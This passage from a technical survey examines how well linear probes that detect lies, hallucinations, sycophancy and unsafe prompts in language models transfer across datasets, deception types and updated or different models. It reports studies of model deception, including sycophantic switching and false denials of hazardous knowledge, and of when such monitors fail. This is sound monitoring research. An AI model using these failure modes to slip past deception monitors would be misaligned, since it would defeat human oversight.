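All the probes read from the same relative depth, so a poor choice of layer could explain part of the failure. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) built transfer matrices for Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and concluded that differences in the best layer did not explain the failures in those models.

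### Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) is a collection of lies generated by open models. It classifies them by why the model lies and by what the lie is about, such as the world, the model itself or something in the prompt. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on the benchmark's training data and 1,000 examples from DolusChat, another collection, then tested them on four of the benchmark's settings. The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at 20% and 66% of the model's depth. The ceiling is the AUROC of probes trained on the test setting itself.

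| Setting | 20% depth | 66% depth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about the model | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Hiding knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous task | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

Choosing the better layer for each setting would give an average of about 0.55, compared with 0.49 and 0.46 for the two fixed layers. The low ceiling for multiple-choice questions may partly reflect labelling errors, since the results of Cooney and colleagues' automated check did not match the labels for about a third of the supposed lies there. The ceiling probes also read a different token, at the end of a follow-up question about deception, so a gap between a probe and its ceiling could come from the choice of token as well as the training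 data.

The reversal in the last row occurs in more than one model. Moustafa and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.12 for Llama-3.3-70B from the original benchmark, and their own probe scored 0.35 on Gemma-2-27B. They conclude that models represent direct fabrications and false denials of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways.

A confound could produce the same reversal. The lie here is a denial that resembles a refusal, while the honest response is an admission of dangerous knowledge. A probe that associates cautious, refusal-like answers with honesty would score the lie as more honest than the admission. Comparing the probe's scores on true and false denials of knowledge would help separate the two explanations.

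### Matching a probe to a type of deception

If one probe can't detect every kind of lie, a researcher could train a separate probe for each kind. Natarajan and colleagues wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, such as exaggeration, concealment and fabricated evidence, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets with Gemma-2-9B.

| Probe | How they chose it | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
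| Default instruction pair | In advance | 0.689 |
| Best on average | With 150 labelled examples from three of the test datasets | 0.721 |
| Best for each dataset | After seeing the results on that dataset | 0.797 |

The 0.797 is an upper limit on what choosing among these probes could achieve, because those choices required labels from the test data. Luck also inflates it. If 16 equally good probes had independent measurement errors of 0.05, the highest-scoring one would appear about 0.09 better than it was. The real errors are correlated because every probe is tested on the same examples, so the inflation is probably smaller.

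To check whether the best probe on each dataset had won by luck, Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe on half of the dataset and checked whether it was also best on the other half. It was in 45% of cases, compared with 6% expected by chance. So different probes suit different datasets, but choosing between them still required labels.

They also tested whether knowing the type of deception is enough. They generated a dataset for each of the 16 types, and the matching probe beat the default on 12 of them and ranked among the top three on 8. This evidence is weaker than it seems because they produced the examples by instructing the model to deceive or not deceive in that way. As with other instructed lies, a probe could succeed by detecting a related instruction.

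Probes trained on each test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Training on labelled examples from the test dataset therefore worked far better than choosing the best existing probe, though some of the near-perfect scores may depend on confounds within each dataset.

### From easy to hard questions

Researchers can't avoid a shift in difficulty if they want a probe for questions that people cannot answer. Mallen and colleagues studied this shift in 2023 on 12 datasets with "quirky" models, which make systematic errors when the prompt names Bob but answer correctly when it names Alice. In addition problems, for example, Bob's answer was the correct total with its first digit increased by one. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

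They report the performance gap recovered,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of one trained to predict correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method was logistic regression on the activations for both possible answers to a question. When trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's, it recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling, and 75% when the test questions were also harder. In the harder test, its AUROC was 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

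The ratio becomes meaningless when the floor and ceiling are close. On questions about who wrote a book, both rounded to 0.64, and the difference-of-means probe recovered 538% of the gap between them.

In this study, CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the data, including Bob's. This was unexpected, because label-free methods like CCS can train on hard questions directly, which should give them an advantage.

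These results depend on how the researchers defined difficulty. They used the size of the smaller number for arithmetic, the population for cities, and the average error of a family of language models for science questions. Mallen and colleagues note that there is no established definition and that common measures correlate poorly with each other. Questions about small towns are hard because few texts mention the towns, but this research is motivated by questions that are hard because people can't check the answers.

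## Why probes transfer between some datasets and not others

A transfer matrix shows where probes fail but not why. Models may represent truth differently in each kind of task, in which case a probe trained on trivia would have nothing to detect in arithmetic. Or models may represent truth both in a general way and in several narrower ways, and training on one dataset would find a mixture of these that works only on that dataset.

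### Separate directions for separate tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue for the first explanation. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, using seven question datasets. Their main results come from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Probes transferred well among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but poorly to or from the biology questions and maths problems.

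Their case for separate representations rests partly on comparing the probes and activations:

- Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The most similar pair, from two general-knowledge datasets, was above 0.7 and also transferred well. Across all pairs, similarity correlated with transfer at 0.59.
- They retrained the probes with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, so that each probe used only some of the 3,584 numbers in an activation. Most pairs of probes had less than 15% of these numbers in common.
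- On a two-dimensional map of the activations, most tasks formed separate clusters. The difference between tasks was much more visible than the difference between correct and incorrect answers.

Azizian and colleagues conclude that models probably have several geometries of truth, which are irreconcilable.

The clusters are the weakest evidence for this, because datasets can form separate clusters even when one direction separates true from false in all of them. In Bürger's formula from earlier, for example, each dataset has its own average activation $\mu_i$, but all of them share the general truth direction $t_G$.

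The cosines are hard to interpret without a baseline. Random directions in 3,584 dimensions nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so 0.4 is far from unrelated. On the other hand, two probes trained for the same concept on different samples won't have a cosine of 1, because each direction contains sampling noise. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) derives the expected similarity for difference-of-means probes. If both probes train on $m$ examples per class from the same source, the class averages are $\delta$ apart, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions, then

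$$\text{cosine} \approx \frac{1}{1 + 2d\sigma^2/(m\delta^2)}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, 500 examples per class and $\delta = 4\sigma$, the expected cosine is only 0.49, yet both probes would have an AUROC of about 0.98 on new data from that source. Real probes can be even less similar. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), ten logistic regression probes, each trained on a different 500 comments from one dataset, had an average cosine of 0.25.

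*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) measured a baseline for hallucination probes on three models by splitting one dataset, TruthfulQA, into halves with different question categories. The difference-of-means directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.85, while directions from different datasets averaged 0.12. Sampling noise therefore can't explain the low similarity between datasets.

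Their results also weaken the argument from sparse probes. When they trained sparse probes on five overlapping portions of the same data, only 4 of each probe's 20 most heavily weighted numbers were shared by all five. Sparse probes for different tasks could therefore use different numbers even if the tasks shared a truth direction.

Lee and colleagues think the directions differ more because the datasets contain different types of hallucination than because of dataset artefacts. Their comparison can't separate these explanations, since the two halves of TruthfulQA share a source and a format as well as a type of error. In a small pilot, they kept the TruthfulQA questions but replaced the ready-made answers with the model's own. The new direction had a cosine of −0.095 with the old one, and the old direction scored 0.477 on the new answers. The subject matter was the same, so the change must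 have come from who wrote the answers or from the kinds of errors in them.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues argue for the second explanation, which they call the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis. They propose that models have truth directions of every degree of generality, from directions that work in all domains to directions that work in just one.

On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four. The five kinds were definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (water boils at 100°C at sea level), logical, fictional (Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor) and ethical. The probe for definitional truth, for example, scored 0.99 on empirical truth. But the same probes did little better than guessing on sycophantic lying and one other kind of lying.

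In the sycophancy data, the model answered a multiple-choice science or maths question, then answered it again after a user with impressive credentials had named an answer. The second answer counted as a lie if the user had named a different answer and the model switched to it, which happened 8.5% of the time. In the honest examples, the user named the model's original answer and the model kept it. The model agrees with the user in both classes, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement.

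The results were similar when Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly. Among these questions, every lie is also a wrong answer, so a general truth probe should detect it. However, the questions are harder than the factual statements, and the model answers them by naming a lettered option, so difficulty or format could explain some of the failure.

A difference in difficulty alone can keep a probe from transferring. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with statements about how many of two listed cities are in a given country. It scored 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Yet a probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" averaged 0.96 on statements about where cities are. In these tests, the kind of processing a statement required predicted transfer better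 than its subject did.

Transfer also depended on the layer, as in Marks and Tegmark's plots. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities almost always scored false negated statements above true ones, but in the middle layers it ranked them correctly. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction $t_G$ about 10%. The two explained equal shares at layer 12, and $t_G$ explained more after that.

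In the second kind of lying, which Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted, the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, and a *true* statement is defined as the lie because it violates the user's expectation. A probe that detected only truth would score 0 on these data, and one that detected only compliance with the user would score 1. The probes scored about 0.55, which could mean that they detect some of each or very little of either.

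The labels also help explain why the probe trained on these data ranked ordinary statements backwards, since it had learned to label true statements as lies. Von Klinski and colleagues used the opposite labels for their forced-opposite questions, counting a false answer as a lie when the model was following instructions, so no probe could match both definitions in such cases.

### Removing general directions to find specific ones

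To show that general and specific directions coexist, Ying and colleagues removed them in stages:

1. Train a probe on all the domains together. If its direction is the unit vector $v$, replace every activation $x$ with $x - (v \cdot x)\,v$, which leaves nothing along $v$.
2. Train another joint probe on the altered activations, remove its direction too, and repeat. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones.
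3. Do the same for smaller groups of domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth.
4. Train probes on one domain at a time, using what remains.

The first general direction classified every domain with an accuracy of at least 0.85. After the shared directions were removed, the probes from the last step still did well on their own domain, but most were near chance on the others. The paper gives the number of shared directions removed as 14 in the text but 21 in a figure caption.

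In another experiment, Ying and colleagues used the LEACE erasure method to remove all linear information about truth for one of the five kinds, then trained new probes on the other kinds. These probes remained perfect on their own data and fell to chance on the erased kind, as the method guarantees. They also stopped transferring to only some of the remaining domains, which suggests that some directions work for several domains but not all. In a model fitted to these results, directions shared by three to six domains had the largest role.

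The specific directions are harder to interpret, because a confound would also produce a direction that predicts the label in only one dataset. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the true statements and their false versions, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced spurious features.

Their best evidence that the specific directions involve truth comes from steering, since steering along a direction that only tracked wording shouldn't make the model's answers more accurate. They steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along specific directions multiplied the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 on average, while steering along the general direction multiplied them by about 0.93. The specific directions that worked did so mainly by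 making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be enough for monitoring, while changing a model's behaviour requires specific ones, but their evidence is limited. The effects are so small that we would need a comparison with random directions to interpret them. The test also favours directions learned from factual data, since every question is factual. The general direction came partly from sycophancy data, and the direction specific to sycophancy reduced the odds even more than the general one did.

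### Comparing scores instead of directions

An ordinary cosine gives equal weight to every dimension, including those along which the activations barely vary. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Probe A gives an activation $x$ the score $w_A \cdot x$, and these scores have variance $w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A$. Their covariance with probe B's scores is $w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B$. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) uses the same formula and describes it as a measure of agreement between scores.

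For example, suppose activations have two uncorrelated components with variances of 100 and 1. The probe directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular, so their ordinary cosine is 0. But the first component accounts for most of the variance in both probes' scores, so the correlation between the scores is $99/101$, or about 0.98.

In the Llama data, most of the variance lies in fewer than 200 of 8,192 dimensions. Most of a probe's weights therefore have little effect on its scores, but noise in those weights pulls the ordinary cosine towards zero. The ordinary cosine was near zero even between the definitional and empirical probes. The weighted cosine predicted the AUROC of transfers between datasets with an $R^2$ of 0.98 (1 is a perfect linear fit), compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

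Low cosine similarities are therefore poor evidence that tasks have separate representations of truth, but the failed transfers reported by Azizian and colleagues don't depend on the choice of similarity measure.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) extended the result to two smaller models and to 24 datasets, including gender classification and standard language benchmarks. The weighted cosine's $R^2$ stayed above 0.93, while the ordinary cosine's fell as low as 0.06.

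They also proved why the relationship between the weighted cosine and AUROC is nearly linear. Let $s$ be the gap between probe A's average scores on the two test classes, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the classes are balanced and the scores are Gaussian, probe A's AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$. If probe B was trained on the test domain and separates its classes almost perfectly, the weighted cosine is close to $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$.

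| Gap $s$ | Weighted cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Both quantities level off as $s$ grows, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line.

The expression $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$ is also the correlation between probe A's scores and the correct labels. A nearly perfect probe B gives about the same score to all true statements and another to all false ones, so correlating with its scores is nearly the same as correlating with the labels. The $R^2$ of 0.98 therefore mostly shows that two measures of probe A's performance on the same data agree. It doesn't explain why some datasets share a direction and others don't.

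The weighted cosine also cannot predict transfer to an unlabelled domain, because training probe B requires labels from that domain. A researcher who has those labels could calculate probe A's AUROC directly. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte acknowledge the need for labels and suggest training probe B with a label-free method such as CCS. But CCS can learn a prominent distractor instead, and the weighted cosine would then measure how well probe A detects the distractor.

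The relationship also weakens if probe B is a difference-of-means probe ($R^2$ of 0.79) or if $\Sigma$ measures only variation within each class (0.83).

The weighted cosine is more useful for comparing two finished probes, since calculating the correlation between their scores requires no labels. If two truth probes disagree on new data, at least one is unreliable there, but agreement doesn't show that both are right, because they may share a confound.

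### What joint training proves

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets and found a single direction that fits all of them. But false statements are labeled as honest in the expectation-inverted data, so this direction can't simply measure whether a statement is true.

The direction could also be a sum of domain-specific ones, so a joint probe can succeed even when the domains have nothing in common. Suppose each of ten domains has its own truth direction, perpendicular to the others, and the averages of true and false statements are 10 standard deviations apart along it. A probe that adds up the ten directions has a gap of $10/\sqrt{10} = 3.2$ standard deviations in every domain, which gives an AUROC of 0.987. On an eleventh domain with its own perpendicular direction, the probe's AUROC is 0.5. Finding several general directions doesn't rule this out, because each domain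 may have several directions of its own, and each general direction could be a sum of different ones.

Azizian and colleagues found that adding up their seven separately trained probes worked about as well as joint training. They take this as evidence that the directions are perpendicular, arguing that overlapping directions would interfere with each other. But the result also fits seven identical directions, since their sum would point the same way and work just as well. Interference would be a problem only if some directions opposed others.

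Testing on a dataset left out of training is a better test. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, its AUROC was substantially lower than that of a probe trained on the seventh. A mixture of 16 small neural networks did no better. Even the best weighted sum of the six datasets' separate probes, with weights chosen using the seventh dataset's labels, scored lower than the seventh dataset's own probe. That probe must therefore use something the others don't, though this could be a confound in the dataset instead of a separate kind of truth.

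Training on more varied data may help probes transfer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, 2024) trained a probe for Llama-2-7B on more than 40 datasets and tested it on kinds of task absent from training, such as summarisation. It was about 70% accurate, 14 percentage points better than a probe trained on one dataset. Variety mattered more than quantity, since an average of ten examples per dataset was enough for good performance.

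This is evidence of some generality, but the training and test datasets may share a confound. In many of them, the correct answers came from the original dataset and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones. A probe that learned to detect GPT-4's style could therefore also do well on the test datasets. Azizian and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the model's own answers and found weaker transfer, though they also had far fewer training datasets.

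The spectrum hypothesis is difficult to test with a transfer matrix alone, because it allows directions of any generality and therefore fits almost any pattern of success and failure. A stronger test would exclude one kind of lying from the training data, use examples of it from a different source and in a different format, and fix the probe before looking at the results. If the probe still detected this kind of lying, that would be evidence of a general direction.

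## Moving a probe to another model

Most of the tests so far used new texts with the same model. But developers also fine-tune or replace models while a probe is monitoring them. Training a new probe requires labelled examples and their activations from the new model, so keeping the old one would take less work.

### Models that share an ancestor

Developers often build several models from one base model, which has learned only to predict text. Instruction tuning turns it into a chat model. Distillation can turn it into a reasoning model by training it on a stronger model's reasoning. Both methods start from the base model's weights, so the activations keep the same number of dimensions and roughly the same coordinate system, and a researcher can apply the base model's probe unchanged.

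Marios Tsatsos tested this in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. For each of four base models, Tsatsos trained a logistic regression to separate safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest, where both kinds contain alarming words. Each probe then scored prompts of types left out of training, first on the base model and then on two of its successors. Each angle in the table is between the base model's difference-of-means direction and the successor's.

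| Base model | AUROC on base model | Change, distilled | Angle, distilled | Change, chat | Angle, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

On OR-Bench, a second set of prompts the probes never trained on, the changes in score ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. With only 450 XSTest prompts, the experiment could have missed a loss of a few hundredths, but the directions changed much more than the scores did. Distillation rotated the directions for properties unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

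A probe's score is $w \cdot x$, so changing the activations perpendicular to $w$ does not change the score. Suppose each activation vector has two components and the probe uses only the first. In the base model, the class averages differ by $(2, 0)$, and both components have noise with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows three ways the difference can rotate by 30 degrees. The share kept is the old probe's class separation, in standard deviations, divided by that of the best new probe.

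| Difference in new model | Noise in second number | AUROC, old probe | AUROC, best new probe | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), no rotation | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| (1.73, 1) | 1 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| (2, 1.15) | 1 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| (2, 1.15) | 2 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

If the difference rotates by 30° without changing length, the old probe's separation falls to $\cos 30° = 0.87$ of its original value, which lowers AUROC by only 0.03. If the difference instead keeps its first component and gains a second, the old probe's separation doesn't change. A new probe can then do better, though not by much if the second component is noisy.

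The distilled models resemble the noisy case. The old probes kept 0.88 to 0.98 of the separation that new probes achieved, whereas $\cos\theta$ was 0.82 to 0.86. New probes also scored slightly higher on all eight successors than the original probes did on the base models. But the margins of error on the fractions kept were at least 0.1, and on two of the four chat models the old probe kept less than $\cos\theta$. The evidence that the angle is a poor guide to transfer is therefore stronger than the evidence about the direction of the rotation.

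When a probe's AUROC stays stable on a new model, its confounds have transferred too. On XSTest, the base-model probes beat the best text-only baseline by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts sound harmful, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of those harmless prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones, so they were partly detecting alarming wording both before and after the move.

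### When fine-tuning changes the scores

Other updates do more damage. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for four safety-related properties on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models in twelve ways. Some updates quantized the weights, storing them with fewer bits. Others fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the weights. Each case in the table is one probe at one layer after one update.

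| Update | Median change in AUROC | Cases losing 0.05 or more | Cases ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three kinds | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

How much the probes lost depended heavily on the property. Probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, while probes trained on XSTest did so in only 8%. The stability that Tsatsos found may therefore be partly due to the use of XSTest. But XSTest probes aren't always stable. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen models to refuse harmful requests, and XSTest probes lost between 0.05 and 0.10 on average across six layers.

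In a sample of 42 cases, new probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The information was still there, but the old direction no longer matched it. Retraining recovered less in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which followed a probe while reinforcement learning trained a model on a coding task. The frozen probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and a probe refitted at each checkpoint reached only 0.792 at the end, so about half of the loss remained. Reinforcement learning can also leave a probe's performance almost unchanged. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that it had barely changed the activations of the four base models, and AUROC moved by at most 0.002.

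Instruction tuning may also change how sycophantic lies relate to other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues trained separate probes on base models and their chat versions, using several kinds of truth but no sycophancy, and tested them on sycophantic lying. For Llama's 70- and 8-billion-parameter models, the AUROC was 0.74 for both base versions, but 0.62 and 0.59 for the respective chat versions. Qwen models showed a similar pattern.

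Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. Instruction tuning also changes many other things, so the comparison can't establish that. The study didn't move a probe between models, but its result shows why testing a moved probe only on plain facts isn't enough. The probe could still work on those facts but no longer detect sycophantic lies.

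### Models with edited beliefs

A drop in a frozen probe's score is harder to interpret when the update was meant to change what the model believes. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained models on synthetic documents that treat invented companies and people as real. They either fine-tuned the chat model directly or used "grafting", which means training the base model and adding the resulting weight changes to the chat model.

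They then measured how well truth probes from the original chat models separated claims about real things from claims about well-known fictional ones. They also asked the models whether those things were real. The "gap in answers" is how much more probability, in percentage points, the model gave to "real" for the real things than for the fictional ones.

| Model | Measure | Original | Direct fine-tuning | Grafting |
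|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | AUROC of frozen probe | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-14B | Gap in answers | 85 | 39 | 63 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | AUROC of frozen probe | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Gap in answers | 87 | 50 | 81 |

On Qwen, direct fine-tuning changed both the probe's results and the model's answers. The model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%, so the probe's lower AUROC might accurately reflect the model's confusion about what is real. On Llama, direct fine-tuning changed the answers a lot but barely changed the probe's ranking. The model may still represent fictional things as fictional while answering otherwise, or the probe may be detecting something other than the model's belief.

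Retraining the probe on the new model wouldn't show whether that model represents Harry Potter as fictional. He would be labeled fictional in the training data either way, and the probe could learn to match the labels from any feature that separates novels from news.

### Why separately trained models don't share coordinates

The individual numbers in an activation have no fixed meaning. In principle, we could rotate all of a model's activations and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, and its output would stay the same. A model's random starting weights and its training determine which of these equivalent arrangements it ends up with. Two models trained separately therefore use different coordinates, even if their activations have the same number of dimensions.

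Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so a probe trained on one can run on the other. Bakker and Louizos tried this with probes that are applied just before a model answers a multiple-choice question and predict either the option it will choose or the correct one. Ordinary probes averaged an AUROC of 0.97 on the models they were trained on, but only 0.48, about chance, when swapped between Llama and Mistral.

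The individual averages ranged from 0.20 to 0.70, and repeated runs differed widely. This is probably because activations vary mostly along a few directions, so a direction that is arbitrary in the new model can still overlap, positively or negatively, with one that predicts the label. A single good result after moving a probe to another model could easily be luck.

### Fitting a map between two models

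One solution is to learn how the two coordinate systems correspond. Run the same unlabelled texts through model A, where the probe works, and model B, where it is needed, and fit a matrix $M$ and a vector $m$ such that

$$x_A \approx M x_B + m$$

Substituting this into the probe's formula gives a probe for model B:

$$w \cdot x_A + b \approx (M^\top w)\cdot x_B + (w \cdot m + b)$$

The new weights are $M^\top w$. A probe's weights transform differently from an activation. If one number is twice as large in A as in B, moving an activation from A to B halves that number, but the probe's weight on it has to double to give the same score.

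With ordinary least squares, $M^\top w$ is exactly the result of a linear regression that predicts the old probe's scores from model B's activations, so the method needs no labels. The new probe therefore imitates the old one, including its response to confounds. If B is a belief-edited version of A and the texts concern the edited facts, the fit pushes the new probe to reproduce what the model represented before the edit.

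In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between two models' activations in both directions at once, with a penalty for activations that did not return to their starting point after being mapped to the other model and back. They trained probes on Pythia-70m and applied them to Pythia-160m activations mapped into the smaller model's coordinates. Averaged over eight classification datasets, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained on Pythia-160m itself.

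These are very small models from one family, trained on the same data, so the result is close to a best case. The map can also lose particular features. Chen and colleagues moved language-switching steering vectors between two Gemma-2 models, and the vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others. A probe moved from a small model to a large one is also limited to the information that the map carries into the small model's shorter activations.

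*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* gives a theoretical version of the same idea. If two models represent the same set of concepts linearly in the way its theorem requires, a probe for any of those concepts in one model has an exact counterpart in the other. Whether real models meet that condition for a given concept has to be tested.

Maps work well for updates of a single model. Duan mapped the updated activations back to the original coordinates and repaired all 111 damaged probes in a set of 216. A probe had to recover only half of its lost AUROC to count as repaired, but probes often recovered much more. The best repaired probes for personal information scored 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

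*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found the same for a model still in training. Frozen probes fell close to chance within 1,500 steps, and a fitted map restored them in all nine cases. A pure rotation accounted for only about half of the drift, and the rest involved stretching or mixing some directions.

### Angles to shared examples

Relative representations avoid fitting a map. The researcher chooses a fixed set of texts, called anchors, and describes each new text by how far its activation is from theirs. With anchors $a_1, \dots, a_k$ and $h(x)$ as a model's activation for text $x$, the new description is

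$$r(x) = \big[\,\theta(h(x), h(a_1)),\ \dots,\ \theta(h(x), h(a_k))\,\big]$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between two activations. The list has $k$ numbers however long the activations are. The researcher trains a probe on these lists from one model and applies it to the lists from another.

For example, suppose each activation in model A is a pair of numbers. The three anchors are a harmful request at $(1, 0)$, an ambiguous one at $(0, 1)$ and a harmless one at $(-1, 0)$. Model B has the same activations rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in length, so its anchors are at $(0, 2)$, $(-2, 0)$ and $(0, -2)$. An ordinary probe trained on A uses the first number as its score. An anchored probe uses the activation's angle to the harmless anchor minus its angle to the harmful one.

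| New text | Activation in A | Activation in B | Angles to anchors, both models | Ordinary probe, A | Ordinary probe, B | Anchored probe, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (1, 1) | (−2, 2) | 45°, 45°, 135° | 1 | −2 | 90 |
| Harmless | (−1, 1) | (−2, −2) | 135°, 45°, 45° | −1 | −2 | −90 |

In model B, the ordinary probe gives both texts the same score, while the anchored probe still separates them. Rotation and uniform scaling preserve angles, but shifting the origin or stretching the space along one direction can change them. Real models also differ by such shifts and stretches, so the method works only to the extent that the angles match between models.

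Bakker and Louizos used 300 to 600 anchors and joined the activations from all layers into one long vector, so they did not have to match layers between models. Between Llama and Mistral, this raised the average AUROC on the trivia tasks from 0.48 to 0.94. The next table covers larger groups of models. For each target, Bakker and Louizos chose the source model whose probe had transferred best to the remaining models, so choosing it required no labels from the target.

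| Prediction | Trained on the same model | Moved from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option, SciQ | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Correct option, MMLU | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe response, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe response, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |

A confound may explain some of the probes' success in the three trivia rows. The models choose the correct option on 96% of SciQ questions, so a probe can match most of the labels by detecting which option the model is about to choose. Probes trained to predict that choice transferred almost perfectly between models, with AUROCs of at least 0.98. On TruthfulQA, the models are right only 69% of the time. Llama-3.2-3B is right on 56% of the questions, and probes moved to it had an average AUROC of 0.46, although a probe trained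 on that model worked well.

Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, the success of transfer had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the target model's accuracy. Bakker and Louizos conclude that moving probes to less accurate models may be less reliable. We would also expect this correlation if the transferred probes detected the model's choice rather than the correct answer. Testing them only on questions that the target model gets wrong would help show which of these they detect.

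Probes can also fail to transfer to capable models. Probes trained on other models to predict whether a maths solution will be correct scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, while a probe trained on that model's own activations scored 0.79. Changing the dataset as well as the model adds to the loss. A probe trained on BeaverTails to detect unsafe responses scored 0.65 on Toxic-chat in a different model.

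Anchored probes that combined six layers also lost less performance than ordinary single-layer probes when a model changed. After the refusal training described earlier, the anchored probes' scores on Qwen2.5-7B fell by at most 0.012, while the ordinary probes' scores fell by 0.05 to 0.08. Scores for single-layer anchored probes fell by 0.065 to 0.13, so the benefit may come from combining layers.

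Leask and Al Moubayed describe another way to express a probe in terms of examples. They write its direction as a weighted sum of activations,

$$w = \sum_i c_i\,h(a_i)$$

and report that as few as 10 texts are enough to maintain performance. Difference of means is a familiar special case, with equal positive weights on one class and equal negative weights on the other. To move the probe, a researcher can keep the weights $c_i$ and recompute the activations in the new model. If every activation has gone through the same linear transformation, so has the direction, and a constant shift cancels out when the weights add up to zero.

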